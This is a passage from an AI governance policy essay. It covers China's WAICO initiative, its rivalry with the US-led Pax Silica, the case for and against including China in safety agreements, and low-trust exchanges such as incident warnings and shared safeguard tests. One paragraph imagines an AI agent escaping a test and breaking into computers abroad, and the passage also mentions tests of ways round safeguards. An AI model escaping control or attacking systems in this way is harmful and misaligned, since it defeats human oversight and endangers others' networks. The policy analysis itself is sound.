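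WAICO held its first summit in Beijing in November. Iran's delegates criticised technological restrictions, asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, and proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The request for access shows how a group without safety conditions could increase the risk from outside developers. If China supplied chips or expertise to states that other governments sanction, c would rise in those states and no rule would lower the chance of harm.

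For now, WAICO will probably affect models and training more than chips, because China has few chips to spare. WAICO has reached some states that other initiatives missed. In the UN count described earlier, only six of 54 African states had endorsed any of the seven main initiatives. WAICO's first 37 signatories include 13 African states, so at least seven of those 13 had endorsed none. If a future safety agreement needed those governments, WAICO would be an obvious place to approach them.

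### Whether two groups compete for the same states

The South China Morning Post describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. None of the Pax Silica participants named earlier is on SESEC's list of WAICO members. But neither group bars its members from joining the other, and China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join WAICO in November.

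The groups also offer different things. Pax Silica aims to secure supplies of chips and materials, and its core members make or finance them. WAICO is aimed mainly at countries that want to use AI but cannot build it. A government could sensibly want both American chips and free Chinese models, as G42 did when it built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen.

Competition is strongest in countries with growing data-centre industries. Five countries face new American licence requirements because of the risk that chips will be diverted, and three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are in WAICO. The United States wants these countries to keep chips away from China, which offers them WAICO membership without conditions. If they came to depend on Chinese technology, they could form a rival bloc like the one that weakened the incentive to join in the ozone model. At present China cannot replace their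 American chips, so they have more to lose by choosing sides than by dealing with both.

Competition for members could also weaken safety conditions, much as rivalry between nuclear suppliers weakened export standards. A government that dislikes American security rules can point out that WAICO has no such rules. But if both groups used the same tests for dangerous models, a country could meet one standard and keep access to both suppliers. SESEC calls it an open question whether WAICO will accommodate different approaches or spread Chinese standards.

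### The case for bringing China in, and the case against

Supporters of including China can argue that a rule covering its leading laboratories would do more about the most powerful outside models than a rule covering 100 states without frontier developers. Membership would also add proportionally less to China's capability than to that of a state starting with almost nothing, because China already has most of what a dangerous project needs.

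Including China could also ease the pressure to cut corners. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of a Chinese rival and spends three extra months testing a model. Its lead shrinks to four months if the rival does not wait, but stays at seven if both accept the same three-month test. The American company can then accept the delay, but only if it believes that the Chinese company is also waiting.

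Critics doubt that anyone could verify whether China was complying with an agreement. Chatham House judged that China is unlikely to let foreigners examine its model weights and training methods, and the commitments made at Seoul show that a published promise may change little. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones secretly did not, the agreement would shift the lead toward China without reducing the danger. Chinese officials have the same reason to distrust the United States, which has repeatedly changed its chip policy and whose testing scheme is voluntary.

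The other fear is that cooperation would pass on know-how. A laboratory that explains how it found a dangerous skill in its model may also teach others how to produce that skill. Both countries have this worry, though Americans have more to lose while they lead. Critics of cooperation therefore tend to prefer keeping the lead and the chip controls. That policy can delay dangerous Chinese models, but Chinese models are still only around seven months behind, and the policy doesn't change what Chinese companies publish.

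### Exchanges that need little trust

Some forms of cooperation would be useful even if neither government believed the other's promises. These forms differ in how much they reveal and how easily the other side can check them.

| What the two sides share | Could the receiver check it? | Does it spread dangerous know-how? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an AI incident | Often, in its own networks | Very little |
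| Tests of whether safeguards hold | Yes, on open-weight models | Some, if it includes new ways round safeguards |
| Tests that bring out dangerous skills | Partly | Yes, potentially a lot |
| Training methods | Only by using them | Yes |

An incident warning could begin when a company discovers that one of its agents has escaped from a test and is breaking into computers abroad. The company would tell its own government, which would send the other government the internet addresses the agent is using and the kinds of systems it is attacking. The receiving government could then look for the same activity in its own networks without needing the model's weights or any account of how the company trained it. A 1986 agreement, reached after the Chernobyl disaster, already requires its parties, including China and the United States, to warn others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation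 across borders.

The company can only report a problem it has noticed, and the EU's experience with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that developers sometimes miss them. GCSP suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, which would suit an investigation but could be too slow for an agent that spreads within hours. A government might also ignore the call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for talking regularly before an emergency. Regular drills and reports of minor incidents would help officials learn what a normal warning looks like.

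American and Chinese testers could start by running the same safeguard test on the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, and comparing results. If the results differed, the testers could find out which method was at fault without revealing anything about a company's private systems. Tests for biological or hacking skills need more care because the questions could help an attacker, so each side could keep its questions secret and share only its scoring rules. In 2025, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues studied which areas of AI safety research rivals could safely share, and they also favoured common protocols, along with methods for verifying agreements.

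These exchanges avoid most of the risk in a larger bargain, but they do not limit what either country trains or releases. To go further, the two governments could agree to bar their companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, as identified by an agreed test. Other states could check compliance without inspectors because anyone can test a published model, much as scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure CFC-11 without entering a Chinese factory. But they would discover a violation only after people had begun downloading the model, and by then nobody could recall it. China would also give up more than the United States, because free models are a large part of what it now offers other countries.
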